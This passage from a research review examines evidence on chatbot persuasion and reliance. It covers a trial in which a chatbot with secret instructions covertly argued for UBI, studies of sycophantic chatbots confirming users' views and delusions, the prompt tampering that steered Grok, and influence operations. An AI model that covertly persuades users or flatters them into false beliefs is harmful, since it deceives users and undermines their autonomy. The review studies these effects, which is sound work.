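4. One of the two ordinary groups, with 632 people, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone else chatted about autumn, and all of them answered the questions again.

Under its secret instructions, the chatbot was to mention UBI only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, to make its case in one or two sentences, and to do this at most once per conversation. When the mention came in a closing paragraph and a second AI model judged it forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

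The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 SD toward the side it argued for, with an interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot also shifted the number of people who would have supported a payment of $1,500 a month to every adult by about 1 in 100, which was not distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by about 21 in 100.

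Both results come from the same pool of participants and concern the same policy, so neither a stubborn sample nor an unusually difficult subject can explain the gap. The effect also showed no sign of building up during the trial. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable difference between people with the covert chatbot and people without it, although they asked only one question about UBI and so were less precise.

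### Why the covert effect was so small

Many people with the covert chatbot never encountered its argument about UBI. The researchers had expected nearly all of them to hear about UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested conversations about economics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the people with the covert chatbot had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI, but it came up in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

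The team chose the subject partly because it would be easy to bring up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so a chatbot secretly promoting a view on either would have had far fewer opportunities.

The rule that total effect is roughly exposure times the effect on each person exposed shows how much this matters. If the covert chatbot affected only the 60% who met the topic, its effect on them was:

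0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

The open conversation's effect was still about six times as large, so scarce exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation and get 0.068 SD. They divide by a smaller number, 0.51, because they count only people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. Their estimate is uncertain, with an interval from zero to 0.136, but even the top is well below 0.36.

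The covert conversations also said less about UBI. Sentences that mentioned it came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many claims, as the laboratory experiments suggest, a passing remark should have little effect. A side experiment fits this explanation. During the familiarisation period, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to be either positive or balanced about it. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. So a covert slant can work when the whole conversation is about the subject, although opinions of social media may be easier to move than opinions of UBI.

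Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to make the argument. The third of people with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Because even 1.87 is a small number, the comparison is little evidence of what twenty such conversations would do.

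Timing probably also made the gap look larger than it was. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas some people with the covert chatbot had last heard about UBI weeks before the survey. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD among participants whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the survey, and 0.087 SD with a one-week window. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others, but the pattern is consistent with the effect fading over time.

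The effect of the open conversation would presumably have faded too. In the *Science* study of 19 language models, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the effect would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, roughly twice the covert chatbot's estimated effect on the people it reached. The team had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. A tenfold difference therefore fairly describes the results on the day of the survey, but perhaps not the lasting effects.

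### How far the result extends

Some features of the trial made covert persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans hold firm views on UBI, participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, and the researchers steered people toward economic topics when exposure was low. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the trial made persuasion harder. The instructions were mild, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade or give it biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form stated that they might encounter persuasive information. The trial also tested a single argument inserted into conversations about other topics. A company could instead slant all of a chatbot's political answers slightly in one direction, which would affect people who raise politics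 themselves. Such people were rare on this service, where about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company faces a trade-off, because a chatbot that pushes harder is easier to notice and loses users. Participants with the covert chatbot agreed more than those with the ordinary one that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. The evidence for lost users therefore comes from what participants said they would do, and they had no rival service to switch to that would have paid them.

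The trial is good evidence that a company could not change many minds by slipping brief political remarks into everyday conversations. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots that people consult directly on politics, or about a company willing to make its persuasion obvious.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used small advertising campaigns to bring people to a persuasive chatbot, and estimated what each persuaded voter would cost:

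cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on each person reached

In their first experiment, the chatbot's effect on opinions of an immigration policy was still about 5 percentage points after five weeks, roughly the same as that of a video of a human advocate. The team used this figure for the chatbot and a much lower one for video advertisements.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
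|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat arranged through Prolific, a company that supplies paid study participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper almost entirely because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to a real campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and 100% for the chatbot.

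With the median answer, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and its cost per persuaded voter about $7. If chatbots lost the same share of their effect outside the laboratory, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The team also used the higher of two estimates of what YouTube advertisements cost. They call their assumptions about advertising conservative and acknowledge that their estimate of the chatbot's effect may be too high, partly because people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta. The figures of $48 to $74 and $100 are therefore better treated as an illustration of the method than as evidence that chatbots are good value.

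Newer models might change the sum in the other direction, since they persuade better than the ones Chen's team used.

Few people accepted the invitation to talk to the chatbot. The advertisement that offered payment reached 8,253 users, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them. Recruiting through Prolific would persuade about 5,500, because it has only around 110,000 active users in the United States. Both estimates count people who would change their opinion on a policy, and nobody measured how participants voted.

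### Whether people act on personal advice

Getting people to see a chatbot's advice is not a problem when they bring their own questions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 adults in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether participants had followed the chatbot's advice.

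Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave suggestions to people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. People seem willing to try much of what a chatbot suggests, and somewhat more willing when it concerns a personal problem. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show whether people follow chatbots more readily than they follow friends.

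All of this relies on what participants reported. Some may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have been planning to do what the chatbot advised anyway. For example, someone who already meant to start running can truthfully report following a chatbot's advice to run.

Luettgau and colleagues were concerned that people did not become more cautious when more was at stake. An AI model rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and participants still followed more than 60% of the advice with high ratings. The team took this as a sign that people may misjudge when to rely on AI. But following sound advice on a serious matter is not a mistake, and most of this advice appears to have been sound. A safety filter trained on the judgments of clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors checked every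 message, and a later review classified only 0.09% of messages as potentially harmful, all of which the filter had already blocked. To test whether people are too trusting, the researchers would have had to give some participants bad advice about their lives, which would be hard to justify.

The advice did not improve people's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, and at the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. This may be because people who act on suggestions are more motivated or in a better position to improve their lives.

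### Reliance over days and weeks

A single conversation cannot show whether reliance grows. Four longer trials give some evidence: *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind; *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI; *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025); and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

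| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers varied | Group without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | A chat of 15–20 minutes on five days in a row | What the chatbot knew about the user | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 chats over three weeks | Whether the chatbot agreed, stayed neutral or challenged | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Text or voice, and the kind of topic | No |
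| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | How much the chatbot sought a relationship, the topic, and memory of earlier chats | No, but 1,506 other people had only one chat |

In all four trials, the researchers paid people to keep talking to a chatbot and usually gave them a list of topics. These trials are closer to everyday life than a quiz, but not as close as the UBI trial, in which people could use the chatbot for anything.

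#### Closeness and advice

In the Google DeepMind trial, participants discussed a different aspect of their relationships, such as how they show appreciation, each day for five days. They gradually felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more receptive to its advice, though the daily increases were small. Because everyone used a chatbot, some of the change could have come from the order of the topics or from answering the same questions five times.

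Akbulut and colleagues mainly tested whether personal information would strengthen these effects. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and a third received neither. Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness. After the first session, people using the personalised versions were less receptive to advice than people using the ordinary one, even though there were no earlier conversations to summarise yet. The wording of the summary version's instructions may have been the cause.

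This trial also included a rare direct test of overreliance. After all five sessions, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. People with the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. But the researchers ran the test only once, and only on people who had used a chatbot all week, so it can't show whether five days of use had made anyone less careful.

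Kirk and colleagues did find a gap in reliance that grew. They asked participants each week whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who talked about emotional and personal matters scored 7.2 points higher in the first week than people who debated British policy, and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. The first gap is unsurprising, since advice about one's own life is probably easier to use than a debate about policy. The gap may have widened because reliance rose among people discussing personal matters or because it fell among people discussing politics.

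#### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues ran that trial mainly to test what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. Here the trait was seeking a relationship, for example by expressing emotions, claiming personal experiences and showing an interest in the user. This gave them five versions of one model, from very formal to very warm.

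Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting more of it, because people sometimes go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. The researchers looked for the same pattern here. In the first session, people rated the warm versions about 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. After the month, people who had used a warm version were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

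The resemblance to addiction is weaker than it sounds. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, and it is normal to feel a little regret when a daily routine ends. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Participants' odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, but the warm versions did not lead to significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones.

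Kirk and colleagues also reported that 23% of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that their sadness at parting increased while their liking declined. If both ratings had drifted up or down at random, about a quarter of people would have fallen into this group. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The label describes only the direction of someone's ratings over four weeks, not whether they found it hard to cope without the chatbot.

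#### Heavy users

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence more directly, by asking how much participants needed the chatbot and how distressed they would be without it. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month more dependent on it. They were also lonelier and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores.

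These links may not be causal, because participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked to the chatbot more and also become lonelier. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbot use raised or lowered loneliness overall. Average daily use stayed almost flat at a little over five minutes, so most people did not come to want more of it. They may have been doing just enough to meet the requirement.

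#### Well-being

People became somewhat more attached to chatbots in these trials, but there was little sign that this made them better or worse off. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no difference between the warm and cold versions in their effect on emotional health, with a narrow interval of −0.05 to 0.05 SD, and no detectable difference in their effect on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, which suggests that the personal conversations did not help or harm them. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty.

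Four weeks is a short time for a friendship or a habit to develop, and these samples came from the general population. A serious harm that affected one user in a thousand would be almost impossible to detect in a trial of 2,000 people.

### Sycophancy and dependence

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common sycophantic advice is and how it affects people. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

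The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had been in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where it made no significant difference whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person.

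It is less clear that sycophancy distorted people's judgment of their own conflicts, because nobody knew who had really been at fault. Someone who blames themselves too much might be right to feel better. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison reply followed the forum's verdict and told people they were in the wrong. Part of the difference may therefore have come from that reply's criticism rather than the other reply's flattery.

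Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and took no side. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies did not measure identical outcomes, so their results don't directly conflict. But they suggest flattery alone may have less effect than the contrast between flattery and criticism.

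The word "dependence" in the title of the paper by Cheng and colleagues also overstates what the experiments measured. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better (by 9%, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues), trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. These are plausible first steps toward dependence, but people say the same about any service they like, and the researchers did not check whether anyone used the chatbot again.

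#### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people over time. Participants discussed unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery could do the most damage. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two sources was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) than among people with the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early in the trial and persisted, but the trial doesn't show that it kept growing.

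The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers suggest that easy agreement from a chatbot makes ordinary conversation seem like hard work. In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic version did expect to need more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, relative or partner understand them.

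Several other feared effects did not appear. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, felt similarly understood by them, and did not differ in intellectual humility or in how they rated themselves against the average person. Satisfaction is a less serious outcome than withdrawal, and because it was one of many secondary measures, the result needs to be replicated. The Google DeepMind trial offers some support for it. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts, and in two of the three groups their comfort with asking people had fallen. That fall is hard to interpret, though, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

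Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Each of those trial conversations lasted only three turns, and first impressions can mislead. Kirk and colleagues found that over a month, a warm chatbot became less appealing and people felt less understood by it. In the three-week sycophancy trial, people felt slightly more understood over time, especially by the chatbot that agreed with them. The appeal of warmth may fade faster than the appeal of agreement, but this is a guess, because the two teams used different models and asked their questions at different times.

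## Usage records, incidents and surveys

Even the longest chatbot trials had to recruit and pay people, and most also set the topics. Company records and surveys cover people who use chatbots for their own reasons. They also cover far more people, so they can pick up rarer problems. Their main weakness is that they have no control group, so a transcript in which someone agrees with a chatbot does not show what that person would have believed without it.

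### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot leaves people *situationally disempowered*. This means that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Deference or the loss of a skill does not count by itself, because a driver who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars, for example, is no less able to live by their values. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic.

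A transcript rarely shows what users value or what they did after closing the app, so the team mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to the potential for harm when a doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which exists even if the doctor never harms the patient.

| Measure | Where the potential for harm comes from | Example of a severe case | Conversations with visible signs of actual harm |
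|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot's replies could give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% |

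Of these measures, reality distortion is the closest to a measure of harm, because a chatbot that confirms a delusion has already made an error. The other measures depend more on what the user leaves to the chatbot, and the advice in a flagged conversation may be good. For example, if a woman asks whether her husband's behaviour is abusive and the chatbot correctly says it is, the conversation could still count toward value judgment distortion.

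#### How common it was

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential on the other two measures was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Personal subjects had much higher rates. Moderate or severe potential on at least one measure appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development.

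Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for Claude, the number with severe reality distortion potential would be:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The rate might differ for another chatbot. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, so a chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters could have a higher rate, unless it also flattered them less. The figure of 76,000 counts conversations rather than people, because the team analysed each conversation separately and could not tell when the same person came back.

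The rates are also uncertain because a language model made the ratings. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. Because severe cases are rare, even a few false alarms could inflate their rate. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The team warns against treating the rates as precise, and the data probably can't support anything more specific than "roughly 1 in 1,000 or fewer".

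#### What happened in them

The false belief usually came from the user, who brought a suspicion or a flattering idea about themselves and asked the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot did, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED". These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each reply. Conversations in which users asked what to do were usually steadier. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating, and the chatbot gave them the exact words, the emojis and an instruction to wait three to four hours before sending the message.

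Signs of actual harm came from what users wrote later in the same conversation. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write, usually to a partner, former partner or relative, and then regretted it. One typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

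Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. They are likely right, but some of the people they counted might have acted the same way without a chatbot. For example, someone who already suspects their family of spying may confront them anyway. Costello's experiments make some causal influence plausible, since chatbots strengthened participants' belief in conspiracy theories, though these participants had started out unsure.

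#### Ratings and the rise during 2025

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential on any of the three measures received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of actual harm to value judgments or actions received a smaller share than average, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs.

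This matters because companies use ratings to train chatbots. The records don't include how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also rated sycophantic replies more highly. Sharma's team also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the model's scores did not favour such replies much, or discourage them.

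In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the release can't be the whole explanation. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If users have fewer technical failures to complain about because models improved, personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones even if their number stays the same. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that chatbots became more harmful.

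### Grok's remarks about South Africa

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when a user tags it. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short Circuits With White Genocide Rants* cites NBC News's count of more than 20 such replies. In Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck describes posting a photo from a dog show and asking Grok whether it was true. Grok's reply called the genocide claim "highly controversial" and then listed arguments people make for it.

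There is good evidence that someone tried to steer Grok. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In the quoted statements, xAI does not say who made the change or why. Space Daily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but chatbots often make things up, including about themselves.

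Nobody appears to have measured whether the replies changed anyone's mind. They probably reached few people directly. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) randomly sampled Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the day of the incident, and found that the median reply had 44 views. A reply under a popular post could have had many more. News coverage then spread the claim much further, but presented it as an example of a malfunction.

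Velez and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how a company could steer what millions of users believe. It also illustrates the difficulty they found in their own trial. Golbeck suspected that someone had hard-coded the answer and that a mistake made it appear far more often than intended, which is how users noticed. Far fewer people would have noticed the slant if Grok had given it only to those who asked about South Africa, but it would also have reached far fewer users.

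### Influence operations

Covert influence operations use fake accounts and websites to make a political message seem to come from ordinary people. OpenAI can see what the operators ask ChatGPT to do, so its reports contain unusually direct evidence of their intentions.

*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports that revealed a good deal about other covert operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of accounts, likely from China, that OpenAI banned in connection with American debates about AI. According to the *June 2026 Threat Report* (OpenAI, 2026), their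 operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts of Russian origin that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

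Some operators are more interested in inflaming political arguments than in winning them. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan mention a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both political sides.

There is much less evidence that these operations have an effect. OpenAI rates them on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond where it started. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a group of accounts that attacked the Philippine president with a cartoon of him taking drugs. OpenAI rated the group Category One, the lowest level, which means that an operation stays on a single platform and shows no sign of breaking out. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports the same rating for a campaign against American data centres. According to The Decoder, no operation in an earlier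 OpenAI report rated above Category Two.

These ratings measure how far a message spread, but a widely shared post may persuade nobody. They also cover only the operations that OpenAI detected. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves OpenAI no record, and the most successful operations may be those that nobody has traced. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to report that it catches misuse early. Even so, the advertising experiment of 2020 would lead us to expect low impact. AI makes messages cheaper to write, but it doesn't make people read them. The operators still needed accounts and websites, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that they typically combined AI with those older tools.

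### Asking Grok to settle an argument

Many people on X ask chatbots to fact-check claims in their arguments. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and colleagues, counts 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots on the platform, between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

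Bobek and colleagues sorted 169,137 exchanges with Grok by purpose. About 37% were requests for information, 18% asked whether a claim was true, and 12.5% were part of a debate, with questions such as "Who is right?". Four fifths of all requests were replies in an existing thread. About 77% of the users in the sample had asked Grok only once, which they take as a sign of shallow adoption. That figure is probably too high because the team had a random sample of replies, not each person's full history, so someone who used Grok ten times could easily appear once.

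Users who tag Grok in an argument are not always asking it to settle the dispute. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", and an AI model classified about a quarter of them as rhetorical or as asking nothing. Some users tag Grok only to mock whoever wrote the post.

#### How good the answers were

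Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Wack and Warren conclude that people on X doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Their conclusion relies on Grok's verdicts, but when they had Perplexity judge a sample of 600 requests, the estimated share of true posts was similar, at 50.2%. The two chatbots may share some errors.

Individual verdicts are less dependable. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, according to updated results from Renault's team cited by Wack and Warren. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only slightly more often, at 59.3%, so the low agreement partly reflects how hard the posts were to judge. An earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, found a wider gap, at 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. Fast-moving news seems to be a particular problem. Chopra (2025),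 in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, reports that researchers found Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about that conflict.

When Grok replies, users often have no other information to rely on. It typically answers within a few minutes, while Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate, take much longer. Among posts in Bobek's sample that received a visible note, the median delay was 21 hours, and in 86% of cases someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. Most posts in both samples never received a visible note.

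#### Whether the answers changed beliefs

Wack and Warren acknowledge that the records from X do not show whether people believed Grok, as do Bobek and colleagues. The best evidence on this comes from experiments. Renault's team showed AI fact-checks to some of 1,592 Americans and found that they improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Responses to Perplexity's fact-checks did not show this partisan split.

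*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that an AI fact-checker lowered people's belief in true headlines it had labelled false, and raised their belief in false headlines when it was unsure. The experiment used a much older model, so it is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots make such mistakes. The results suggest that readers may treat an uncertain answer as mild support for a claim.

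An experiment shows its participants the verdict, but most of Grok's replies on X have only a few dozen views. The replies probably mainly affect the person who asked, and perhaps whoever that person was arguing with.

### How many people use chatbots for news and advice

Survey estimates of the use of AI chatbots for news vary widely depending on the question asked. Pew Research Center covers the United States in *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* and in a later survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a third Pew poll, on breaking news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) has the widest international figures, drawn from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

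| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | 5,153 US adults | How often they get news from AI chatbots | Often 2%, sometimes 7%, rarely 16%, never 75% |
| Mediaite, reporting a 2025 Pew poll | US adults | Where they look first for information about a breaking news event | Chatbots 1%, social media 19%, search engines 28%, preferred news organisation 36% |
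| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Whether they use chatbots for getting news | 13% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Adults in 48 markets | Whether they use AI chatbots for news weekly | 10%, up from 7% in 2025 |

For American adults alone, the answer could therefore be 1%, 9%, 13% or 25%, and a headline could accurately report any of these figures. Only 1% of people in the international survey called AI their main source of news. The growth in that survey came mostly from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no rise in the UK or the US. Social media reaches far more people. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* finds that social and video networks have overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used source of news.

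Chatbots have spread faster for other purposes. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults use them and about a quarter do so every day. Around four in ten use them to search for information, no more than a quarter for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support. Pew's earlier surveys asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, so some of the apparent growth since 2024 may come from the new wording.

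Counts of chatbot users also leave out people who see AI answers without looking for them. Six in ten American adults say they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, a larger share than say they use a chatbot.

There is less survey evidence on political questions. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news. Both figures are above average, but these groups also tend to follow the news more closely. Political conversations were rare in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

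### Trust and checking

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% said they trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was higher among chatbot users (44%) than among non-users (17%).

A single survey can't show whether use built this trust or trust led to use, but Velez and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly. Average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale during the first four weeks of their trial. The rise is small, and the researchers paid everyone to use the service, but it suggests that trust can grow with use even without proof that the chatbot deserves it.

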